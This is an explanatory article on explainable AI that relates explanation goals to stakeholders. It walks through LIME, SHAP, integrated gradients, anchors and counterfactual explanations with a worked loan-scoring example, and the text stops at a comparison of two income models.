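# Which explainability techniques serve which goals: understanding, transparency, intelligibility and auditability

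## What does each of the four goals ask for?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field that researches ways to show people how and why AI systems produce their outputs. Most of its methods deal with machine learning, where a computer fits a model to past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. When a model combines millions of quantities, even its developers cannot tell by inspecting it why a given input leads to a given output. Lenders, employers and parole boards use these models for decisions about individuals, so lawyers and regulators, as well as engineers, now ask for explanations.

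In the 1970s, researchers were already trying to explain expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules that had become too complex for users to follow. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives three causes for the revival of interest in explainability around 2016. Developers of neural networks needed tools to explain their results, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and industrial firms wanted to put AI into safety-critical products. These groups all asked for explanations, meaning information produced to show a person how or why a model gives its outputs, but for different purposes.

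### A refused loan application

A very small lending model is enough to tell the purposes apart. Suppose that a bank computes for every applicant

score = 0.5 + 0.02 × (income − 40) − 0.05 × (debt − 8)

with income and debt in thousands of euros, and grants the loan if the score is 0.5 or more. Someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 8 lands exactly on the threshold. From there, each further thousand euros of income adds 0.02 to the score and each further thousand of debt takes 0.05 away. One applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 10. Her income lowers the score by 0.2 and her debt lowers it by 0.1, which leaves 0.2, and the bank refuses her.

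Real credit models have more inputs, but their form is not always much more complicated. The American credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, which also uses a weighted sum of the inputs. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the company gave interpretability as a reason for the choice.

### Four goals and the people who have them

Understanding an outcome means being able to say why an output arose and what would have changed it. It is usually the decision subject, the person the decision is about, who wants this. The applicant understands her refusal if she knows that her income and debt both lowered her score, and that she would have got the loan with an income of 45 and the same debt. She does not need to know how the bank built the model or how it treats anyone else.

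Transparency means that information about how an organisation makes its decisions is available to those entitled to it, usually regulators. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that a provider (the organisation that runs the model and gives out the explanation) may release raw information, and that turning it into something people can follow takes further work. If the bank sends its supervisor the formula, a description of the past loans behind it and the minutes of the meeting that fixed the threshold, the bank is transparent to the supervisor but may still be entirely opaque to the applicant. For this reason, *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) treats transparency as a relation. A system is transparent to someone in a given role to the degree that its structure contains the answers to the questions that someone in that role can legitimately ask. The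 paper deliberately sets aside whether the person would understand the answers.

A system is intelligible when a given audience can understand how it works, often through a simplified account. Operators, such as the loan officers who work with the scores, and developers both want this, but at quite different levels of detail. A decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, shows how intelligibility differs from transparency. A reader with some background can follow a small tree. Every branch of a very large tree is just as visible, but many readers can no longer process the structure, as Sokol and Flach (2021) observe in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*. Even small trees can mislead readers, and Sokol and Flach cite a finding that people without technical training take the question at the top of the tree for the most important one.

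Auditability means that an independent party can check a system against a stated standard without relying on the provider's word. Auditors want this, often on behalf of a regulator. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write that the check depends on documentation, traceable data, access to logs and information about the model. They say independence matters because companies' internal audit teams seldom share their results with outsiders, and the public does not regard those teams as independent. For the loan model, the standard might be a maximum gap between the approval rates of men and women. The auditor would have to measure that gap from test applications or past decisions rather than rely on the bank's report.

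A provider can meet some of these goals and miss others. If the bank published its formula but kept no logs, nobody could confirm that it applied the formula to this applicant. An auditor could measure approval rates on a secret model that the bank has explained to no one. Verma and colleagues define auditability so that it holds or fails "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". But they also count the opacity of complex models among the main technical obstacles to auditing, so the goals are less separate in practice.

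### The same words in other hands

Authors define these terms differently, and their definitions of transparency vary most. For Lipton, transparency is the opposite of opacity and "connotes some sense of understanding the mechanism by which the model works". He looks for it at three levels: whether a person could step through the entire model in reasonable time (simulatability), whether each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), and whether the training procedure has known properties, such as always arriving at the same solution. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* instead treats questions about how a model functions as part of interpretability, and uses transparency for how people designed, tested and now govern the system.

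The bank's loan formula is transparent by Lipton's standard, because anyone can work through it with a pencil. But it does very little to make the bank transparent by Mittelstadt's standard, since it does not show who chose the threshold or what testing the bank did before using it. The definition of transparency given earlier covers both kinds of information, but does not require anyone to understand it.

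Other sources define these terms differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency that is now under revision, associates transparency with "what happened", explainability with "how" and interpretability with "why". *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) lists seven meanings of transparency, including intelligibility. Sokol and Flach collect seventeen terms that the literature uses more or less interchangeably. They find that many definitions are circular, with explainability defined in terms of interpretability, and interpretability in terms of making sense of a model.

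Sources also disagree about how the goals relate to each other. Beaudouin and colleagues arrange them in a sequence that starts with explainability as part of transparency. Transparency contributes to traceability, the ability to locate the factors and records behind a decision. Traceability contributes to auditability because auditors must find information before they can evaluate it. Accountability is at the top of the sequence and means that an actor must answer for its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Beaudouin and colleagues acknowledge that others order the concepts differently. Waltl and Vogl make transparency part of explainability, and the European Commission places explainability, traceability and communication side by side under transparency.

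The sequence in Beaudouin and colleagues is reasonable as a list of what tends to help with what, but each step doesn't always require the one before it or guarantee the one after it. An auditor can measure a secret model's approval rates without an explanation of how it works. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency, but adds that a transparent system need not be accurate, secure or fair.

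### Scope, timing and access

The scope of an explanation technique helps determine which of the goals it can reach. A local explanation covers one output, or the model's behaviour near one input, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. For example, "With your debt, an income of 45 would have been enough" is a local explanation and would be wrong for someone with a debt of 12, whereas the formula itself is a global explanation.

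Another difference is whether the model itself can be read. An interpretable-by-design model, such as the loan formula, a points score or a short list of rules, is simple enough to read directly. If the bank replaced the formula with a neural network, it would need post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes for a trained model that people can't read directly. A post-hoc explanation can be local or global, although some authors, including Beaudouin and colleagues, treat "local" and "post-hoc" as synonyms. Mittelstadt describes global methods that train a single decision tree to imitate a whole complex model. Such an imitation is called a surrogate model, and its fidelity is how often, or how closely, it agrees with the original. The lower the fidelity, the less a reader can learn about the original from the surrogate.

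A model with a simple form can still be hard to read. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The meaning of a linear model's weights can also depend on which inputs are included, so a person who reads a weight correctly may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

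The last distinction is how much access the investigator has. With black-box access, the investigator can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while white-box access also shows the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds an intermediate grey-box level, with limited internal information, and a separate category called outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. These boundaries are not standard, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as white-box access. It also argues that an audit should have at least black-box access to the trained model, because this yields concrete evidence about the specific system being examined.

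How much black-box access reveals depends heavily on the model. Someone who knows that the bank's score is a weighted sum of income and debt, and who can see the scores, needs three queries to recover the whole formula. For example, an income of 40 with a debt of 8 returns 0.5, raising the income to 41 returns 0.52, and raising only the debt to 9 returns 0.45. If the bank discloses only "approved" or "refused", recovering the formula takes many more queries. For a network with hundreds of interacting inputs, no practical number of queries would be enough. Even a perfect reconstruction would not reveal which past loans the bank used to set the weights, which is outside-the-box information.

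### Suitable for what, for whom and why

If people want different things, it makes little sense to ask which explanation technique is best. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applies a principle from the theory of knowledge to XAI: someone who wants to know or understand something ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end. In XAI, the technique is the means, and the topic and the stakeholder fix the end. The topic is what the technique is to explain (a single output, the relation between inputs and outputs, the internal state of the system), and the stakeholder is the person who is to receive the explanation. Buchholz then adds the goal, which is the reason the stakeholder wants the explanation.

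Two well-known local techniques illustrate the scheme. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model that approximates the complex one near the case being explained. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output.

| | LIME | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Predictions in one part of the data | Relation between inputs and outputs |
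| Stakeholder | People who operate the system or decide with its help | Decision subjects |
| Instrument | Local approximation of the complex model | Statement of the form "if your income had been …" |
| Goal | Trust in the system | Being informed, contesting the decision, getting a different result in future |

Buchholz concedes that the exact entries are open to debate, but they are useful for exposing mismatches. For example, if the bank used a neural network, a loan officer who wanted to know how it behaves for applicants with incomes near 30 would learn little from a counterfactual statement about one applicant, and the applicant would learn little from a table of local weights.

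Topic and stakeholder have to be specified separately because the same person can ask about different things. Buchholz imagines a loan applicant with an interest in machine learning who wants to know both why the bank refused her and how the system works internally. Each question needs its own technique. The scheme also separates whether a technique explains the topic to the person from whether the explanation furthers the person's goal, since a technique can do one without the other.

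The account states the condition that a suitable technique must meet, but whether LIME helps a loan officer has to be tested by experiment. The account also can't be used to judge a technique when the end is vague, and Buchholz observes that the GDPR and the draft of the EU's AI Act both require transparency without specifying what the recipient should come to know. Finally, the account leaves out costs. Beaudouin and colleagues, who also start from the audience and the context, identify seven kinds of cost and consider an explanation socially useful only if its total benefits exceed them.

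### Who the stakeholders are

Applying the scheme requires a list of stakeholders and what they want. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) compiles one from more than a hundred publications and divides stakeholders into five classes. Users want usable systems and a basis for deciding how much to trust them. Developers want to verify that a system works as intended and to improve its performance. Affected parties want fairness and ethical treatment. Deployers, who decide where to use a system, want staff to accept it and its use to be legal. Regulators want trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable. The review found 29 wants in total. Most of the publications asserted that explanations would help to satisfy them, but only a minority tested this.

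In Langer and colleagues' model, explanations satisfy wants only indirectly. A technique provides information, the information changes a person's understanding, and that understanding affects whether the want is met. Context influences the last two steps. The model also splits every want into two facets. The substantial facet is whether the system has the desired property, and the epistemic facet is whether the person can tell. Suppose an explanation of the loan formula lets a regulator see that the formula disadvantages young people, who tend to earn less. The regulator can now judge the formula's fairness, but the formula remains just as unfair until somebody changes it.

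*Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) distinguishes three groups of people by their goals rather than their jobs. Each group needs a different kind of intelligibility. Affectees, who are affected by the system but control at most its inputs, need to know which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. Users need to know what the system is for and under what conditions it works. Engineers, who want to change the system, need to know the causal process inside it. A loan applicant doesn't need to know that process. Her score can be written as 0.1 + 0.02 × income − 0.05 × debt or in an equivalent form, and it makes no difference to her which one the program computes. Companies that want to protect trade secrets can therefore still provide everything that Affectees and Users need.

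Zhou and Danks caution that an input Affectees learn about may change the system's output without affecting anything in the world. For example, a symptom may change a diagnostic program's output even though removing the symptom would not cure the disease. They also accept that false statements can increase intelligibility. A simplification that leaves out rare cases, for instance, may help a loan officer who never sees those cases.

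Neither framework has a separate class for auditors. In Langer and colleagues' framework, the closest class is the regulator, to whom they give a watchdog function. In Zhou and Danks's, an auditor who wants to examine the inner workings counts as an Engineer. The omission matters because a simplification that is strictly false can make an explanation more intelligible but unfit for an audit. A helpful simplification does a loan officer no harm, but an auditor who accepts one from the bank is relying on the bank's word, and the rare cases it leaves out may be the ones in which the model breaks the standard.

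Current transparency practices seem to serve some groups better than others. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build such systems and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of the end-users said that current practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. Yet the three groups gave similar accounts of what transparency should achieve, centred on accuracy and privacy, and their priorities shifted with the situation, which complicates the idea that the groups want different things. The percentages do not carry over to lending, because respondents had chatbots and similar tools in mind, not credit decisions, and the researchers recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts. The results do fit Zhou and Danks's view that a person's task matters more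 than their job title.

### Five questions about one refusal

Brännström and colleagues assessed an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, and they give one question for each role. A candidate asks why she was rejected, a recruiter asks how the scores were produced, and an auditor asks whether all candidates are treated equally. Similar questions apply to the refused loan.

| Who asks | Goal | Question about the refusal |
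|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Understanding | Why did the bank refuse me, and what would have changed the result? |
| Loan officer | Intelligibility | How does the model weigh income against debt, and can I rely on it for an applicant like this one? |
| Developer | Intelligibility | Does the program compute the score as intended, and what in the past loans led to a weight of 0.05 on debt? |
| Regulator | Transparency | What information does the bank use, who set the threshold at 0.5, and on what grounds? |
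| Auditor | Auditability | Did the bank apply this formula to this applicant, and do its decisions as a whole meet the stated standard? |

The formula fully answers the applicant's question and partly answers the loan officer's. It does not answer the regulator's question about the threshold, and it does not prove to the auditor what the bank's computers did. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for describing many kinds of explanation methods, concludes more generally that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need. Sometimes no technique can meet that need because the information does not exist. For example, if the bank kept no record of where it got the figure of 10 for the applicant's debt, even a faithful analysis of the model cannot show whether the figure was right.

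## How do local methods explain a single decision?

Many methods for explaining a single output need only black-box access. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) sorts these into two families. Perturbation methods alter the model's input features and report an effect for each one. Contrastive methods compare the case with similar ones, such as the nearest case with a different decision. Gradient methods are a separate group because they usually need access to the model's internals.

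The refused loan applicant, with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and a score of 0.2, is a convenient test case because the scoring formula has only two inputs. The formula is simple enough to understand without a special method, so a reader can check every result by hand. In the formulas below, x stands for the applicant's data and f(x) for the score.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work on any model, on the idea that even a very complicated one may behave almost like a weighted sum close to a single case. For the applicant, the procedure is:

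1. Invent many applicants by altering her income and debt, for example (33, 10), (30, 12) and (27, 9).
2. Submit each of them to the model and record the scores, here 0.26, 0.10 and 0.19.
3. Give each invented applicant a weight that is larger the more similar they are to the real one.
4. Select the features to show, up to a fixed maximum.
5. Fit a weighted sum of those features to the recorded scores, so that errors on similar applicants count for more.

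In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the invented applicants, f(z) is the bank's score for each, g(z) is the simple model's score, π(z) is the similarity weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the applicant, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. An invented applicant at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets only 0.02. Their penalty is a strict limit on the number of features, with no cost below it.

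LIME finds the weighted sum g that best approximates the model for applicants similar to this one. Because the bank's model is also a weighted sum, g can match every score exactly, and LIME recovers the weights 0.02 for income and −0.05 for debt.

In the original paper, each feature of g indicates whether a part of the input is present. That part is a word in a text or a patch of similar pixels in an image, and LIME greys out a patch to make it "absent". The loan example uses the amounts themselves as features, so the weights are effects per thousand euros.

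### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between the applicant's score and a base score among the features. The base score is the average prediction, which is the best guess for someone whose data are all unknown. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a general form of feature attribution, which gives each feature a number meant to represent its share of the output.

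The rule for dividing the gap comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. SHAP treats the features as the players and the score as the winnings. It reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how the expected score changes at each step, repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

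Suppose the bank's average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 8, which gives a base of 0.5. Revealing the income first lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.3, and then revealing the debt lowers it to 0.2. If the debt is revealed first, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.2. Either way, income contributes −0.2 and debt contributes −0.1.

The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

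where φᵢ is the attribution to feature i and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The term v(S) is the expected score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others are unknown. The second bracket is therefore the effect of revealing feature i after the features in S, and the first is the proportion of orders in which exactly those features come before i. With two features, both possible sets have a weight of one half.

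For a weighted sum of independent features, the formula reduces to each feature's weight times its difference from the average, which gives 0.02 × (30 − 40) = −0.2 and −0.05 × (10 − 8) = −0.1. In this special case, Lundberg and Lee use the model's constant term as the base, which is 0.1 in the loan formula. But the attributions add up to the applicant's score only if the base is the average prediction, 0.5.

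Averaging over orders matters when features interact. Suppose the bank also deducts 0.1 from anyone who has both a low income and high debt, as this applicant does. Whichever feature comes second triggers the deduction. SHAP splits it equally between the two, so income gets −0.25 and debt gets −0.15.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once we define what it means for a feature to be unknown, only this division has all three of these properties: the attributions and the base add up to the score; a missing feature gets zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

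Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a value for every subset of features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, puts the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, programs sample the subsets. Kernel SHAP does this with the same kind of regression as LIME. It uses switches, omits the complexity penalty, and applies similarity weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to make the result equal the Shapley values. For models made of decision trees, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP gives exact values.

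### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient lists the slope of the score for each input, which is how fast the score would change if only that input changed by a very small amount. For the applicant, the slopes are ∂f/∂income = 0.02 and ∂f/∂debt = −0.05. LIME gave the same numbers only because the loan formula has the same slopes everywhere. For a neural network, a computer calculates all the slopes in a single backward pass, which developers also use in training.

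Slopes can miss an important feature when the model is flat around the case. Suppose that the bank adopts a second model in which income counts only above 35:

score = 0.3 + 0.04 × (income above 35) − 0.05 × (debt − 8)

The applicant still scores 0.2, and someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 8 still scores 0.5. But at an income of 30 the slope for income is zero, even though income accounts for most of the gap between the two scores.

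Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to meet two requirements. The first, sensitivity, rules out this failure. If a case differs from a reference case in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The second, implementation invariance, is that two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions, even if they are built differently.

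The method starts from a reference case, the baseline, and moves to the actual case in a straight line. It computes the gradient at many points on the way, averages the slopes for each input, and multiplies each average by the total change in that input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here xᵢ is the applicant's value for feature i, x′ᵢ is the baseline's value, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. The method measures how much each input contributes to the change in score from the baseline to the applicant. In practice, programs replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

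With the average applicant as the baseline, the original loan formula gives 0.02 × (−10) = −0.2 for income and −0.05 × 2 = −0.1 for debt. The second model gives the same result because its income slope is 0.04 on the first half of the path, from 40 to 35, and zero on the second half, which averages to 0.02. The attributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness.

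SHAP and integrated gradients agree here because income and debt affect the score separately. They can differ when inputs interact, as in a model that computes a²b. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero for both, SHAP attributes half the output to each input, because the output is zero if either input is zero. Integrated gradients attributes two thirds to a and one third to b, because the output is more sensitive to a along the path from the baseline to the inputs.

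The original paper also claimed that integrated gradients was unique, but later researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the claim by giving four sets of requirements. For each set, integrated gradients is the only method in a stated class that satisfies it. Someone who does not accept the requirements can still reasonably prefer another path or another method.

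### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is almost enough on its own to determine the model's decision. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed the method partly because LIME does not show where its weights stop applying. In the paper's example, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in a review that calls a film "not bad", and a reader may wrongly apply that weight to "not good". The anchor for the first review is "not" and "bad" together, and it applies only to reviews that contain both words.

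A rule A that the applicant satisfies is an anchor if

P( c(z) = c(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

where c(x) is the decision on the applicant, c(z) is the decision on a randomly drawn case z, and τ is the required precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The search begins with an empty rule that covers everyone. At each step it forms candidates by adding one condition that is true of the applicant, tests them on sampled cases and keeps the most precise. The program takes more samples when two candidates are hard to tell apart, and it stops when it is confident that a rule has reached τ. Among rules that qualify, the method favours the one with the greatest coverage, the proportion of all cases to which the rule applies.

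For the refused applicant, "income at most 30 and debt at least 10" is an anchor. No one covered by the rule can score above her 0.2, so the bank refuses them all. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls a rule with a precision of 1 a perfect anchor.

The rule "income at most 39 and debt at least 8" is also perfect, since the best possible score under it is 0.48, and it covers more people. "Income at most 30" is simpler but imperfect, because the bank would lend to someone with an income of 30 and a debt of 4. If such exceptions make up 3% of applicants with incomes of at most 30, the rule has a precision of 0.97 and still passes a threshold of 0.95. A reader who assumed the rule had no exceptions would be wrong about those applicants.

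Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a model of 400 decision trees that predicted bad loans on the Lending Club website. For one borrower, the anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For another, who was predicted to repay, the anchor was a FICO score between 649 and 699 together with a loan of between $5,400 and $10,000. The credit score alone was evidently enough to determine the prediction in extreme cases, but in the middle of the range the prediction also depended on the size of the loan.

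### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations along with a way to compute them. The method searches for a new set of inputs x′ that reaches a target score and stays as close as possible to the applicant's data. It does this by solving

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

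where y′ is the target score, d(x, x′) is the distance between the real and altered data, and λ sets how heavily a missed target counts. The program searches for the best x′, increases λ and searches again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues repeat the search from several random starting points, because a search can settle on a solution that is only the best in its vicinity. These different solutions can themselves be useful as a set of alternatives.

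The question is what smallest change would have led to the other decision, and there may be several acceptable answers. The applicant needs another 0.3 to reach 0.5. She could get there if her income alone rose from 30 to 45, or if her debt alone fell from 10 to 4. An income of 35 with a debt of 6 would also reach exactly 0.5.

Günther and colleagues call the closest point with the other decision a strong counterfactual, and any point with the other decision a weak one. An income of 80 is a weak counterfactual for this applicant. It is true of the model but a very poor guide for her. Real search programs do not guarantee finding the closest point, so the counterfactual a bank sends may lie somewhere between the two.

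### Why the answers differ

| Method | Question | Answer for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which weighted sum imitates the model near her? | 0.02 per thousand of income, −0.05 per thousand of debt |
| Gradient | How fast does the score change from where she is? | 0.02 and −0.05 |
| SHAP | How do her features share the gap from the average score? | Income −0.2, debt −0.1, from a base of 0.5 |
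| Integrated gradients | How does the gap build up on the way from a baseline? | Income −0.2, debt −0.1, from the average applicant |
| Anchor | What is enough for a refusal? | Income at most 30 and debt at least 10 |
| Counterfactual | What would have been enough for approval? | Income 45, or debt 4 |

LIME and the gradient rank debt above income, while SHAP and integrated gradients put income first. Both rankings are correct. The first two methods measure the effect of each additional euro, and a thousand euros of debt moves the score more than a thousand euros of income. The other two measure the effect of the applicant's difference from the average, and her income is ten thousand euros below average while her debt is only two thousand above.

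The applicant also cannot infer one method's answer from another's. SHAP measures her distance from the average applicant, but she needs to know her distance from the threshold. Although SHAP shows income as the larger problem, an average income would not get her the loan. With an income of 40 and a debt of 10, she would score 0.4 and the bank would refuse her again. The anchor doesn't show her how to get approved either, because it only gives a condition that is enough for refusal. An income of 31 would take her outside the rule, but many applicants outside it are also refused.

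According to Sarpong and Commey, a disagreement between two attribution methods reveals something about the model only if both methods use the same settings. They cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six attribution methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Sarpong and Commey attribute much of this disagreement to the methods addressing different questions, and argue that no one can say which method is right until the question is specified.

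### What the provider chooses

Even after choosing a method, the provider has to settle several things that the applicant normally never sees. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the most important is the baseline. The loan formula gives these results for the same applicant and the same score of 0.2:

| Baseline (income, debt) | Baseline score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (40, 8) | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
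| Typical approved applicant (50, 6) | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Another refused applicant (25, 10) | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| All zeros (0, 0) | 0.1 | +0.6 | −0.5 |

In the last two rows, income counts in her favour. A bank that wanted to draw attention away from income could choose the third baseline without reporting anything false. Sarpong and Commey note that many programs use all zeros by default, which they say is often "pathological". In an image, zero usually means black, so a black pixel gets no attribution because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even if the model relies on a dark shape. A provider can also average over many baselines. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines integrated gradients in this more general way.

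SHAP also requires a choice about how to fill in unknown features. The interventional version draws their values from the whole population, while the conditional version draws them only from people who share the known values. Suppose that applicants with an income of 30 have an average debt of 9, and applicants with a debt of 10 have an average income of 35. Under the conditional version, revealing her income also reveals something about her debt, and the attributions move from −0.2 and −0.1 to −0.175 and −0.125.

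Researchers disagree about which version is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the interventional one, because the conditional one does not separate correlation from influence on the output. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of features that never occur. The two sides seem to have different uses in mind. The interventional version suits someone who wants to know how the program handles its inputs, and the conditional version suits someone who wants to know what a feature indicates about real applicants.

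In LIME, the corresponding choice is the neighbourhood. It doesn't affect the result for the original loan formula, but it does for the second model, where income counts only above 35. If the invented applicants all have incomes between 27 and 33, LIME gives income a weight of zero. If they are spread evenly between 10 and 50 and count equally, the weight is about 0.013. Wachter and colleagues show a more extreme case with a curve of one variable, where straight lines fitted around the same point slope upwards or downwards depending on the range they cover.

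The provider also chooses whether LIME explains the score or only the decision. Among applicants with incomes from 28 to 32 and debts from 9 to 11, the highest score is 0.29, so the bank refuses everyone. A LIME explanation of the decision in this neighbourhood would give both features a weight of zero.

LIME's explanations can also vary by chance, because it draws its invented cases at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because distant samples count for little. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) concludes that fitting a LIME explanation adds uncertainty that people should not overlook, and Carrillo and colleagues give the same warning about black-box methods generally. The problem doesn't appear with the loan formula, because any varied sample gives the same weights, but with a curved model two runs can produce different explanations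 of the same decision. Anchors also depend on the sampled cases. For example, "Income at most 30" would fall short of the 0.95 threshold in a population where a tenth of low earners had almost no debt.

For a counterfactual, the main choice is the distance measure. In plain thousands of euros, cutting the debt by 6 is a smaller change than raising the income by 15. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of people's values from the middle value:

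d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the features. If the MAD is 10 for income and 3 for debt, the income change counts as 1.5 and the debt change as 2, and the applicant hears about her income. If the MAD for debt is 5, the debt change counts as only 1.2, and she hears about her debt. A third measure, the sum of squared changes in thousands of euros, favours small changes to everything and leads to an income of about 32.1 with a debt of about 4.8.

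Wachter and colleagues saw much larger effects with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. They asked what changes to these inputs would bring each prediction to the overall average. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 48, unscaled squared distance produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. Grade averages vary over a much narrower range than test scores, so a drop of more than five points counted as a small change. With the MAD-based measure, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the test score fell to 32.4.

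The same experiment shows why it matters which features a counterfactual may change. When race could take only its two valid values, the counterfactuals for both Black students in the examples included being white. If a provider had held race fixed, those students would have heard only about other features. Holding such features fixed can make a counterfactual more useful as advice, since nobody can change their race or become younger. But it can also hide that the decision depended on a protected characteristic, which bears on whether the person has grounds for a challenge.

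The counterfactual also assumes that the other features stay constant. The applicant might raise her income by changing jobs, and a real credit model could penalise her short time in the new job. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because accurate causal models are difficult to build, and they suggest offering several varied counterfactuals instead of one. They also note that a provider can make the alternative realistic by combining changes, for instance to income and career.

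### Which method suits whom

For a decision subject, counterfactuals are the most useful of these methods. They show the applicant an amount in euros and the result it would have produced. The bank should give her at least one counterfactual for income and one for debt, since she may be able to repay a loan but not to get a raise. SHAP can also help if she wants to know why she did worse than others, provided the bank tells her which group she is being compared with.

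The loan officer, an operator, sees many applicants and has to judge whether the model's reasons make sense in each case. Buchholz assigned LIME to this role, and it suits an officer who can compare a few weights with their own knowledge of lending. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor who sees that sneezing and headache counted toward a model's flu prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. An anchor is better for an officer who wants to predict the next decision, because the officer can easily tell whether the next applicant satisfies the rule. Near the threshold, anchors may become long and cover few people, so weights would be more useful there.

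Gradients and integrated gradients are most useful to developers, who have the white-box access these methods usually need and can run them on many cases with little compute. LIME is slower on large models. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network with it, but under three seconds for a model of 1,000 decision trees. However, developers can use LIME to compare models of entirely different kinds.

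Unlike the applicant and the loan officer, a developer looks for signs that the model has learned the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows to clean the data, and can rerun the explanation with other neighbourhoods or baselines to test the suspicion. The other two usually have to accept the settings that the provider chose.

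## What can be concluded about a model from a local explanation?

A local explanation describes a model at one point, but people usually want to draw conclusions about other points. An applicant who reads that her income counted against her will probably infer that a higher income would have helped. She would be right about the bank's formula, because in a weighted sum a change in income has the same effect at every point. Two sets of theorems show that such inferences can fail for more complicated models, even when an honest provider computes the explanation exactly.

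### One feature, two models

Suppose that a lender scores people on income alone, and that its five past applicants had incomes from 20 to 60 thousand euros. It might use either of these models:

| Income | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Score in model B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

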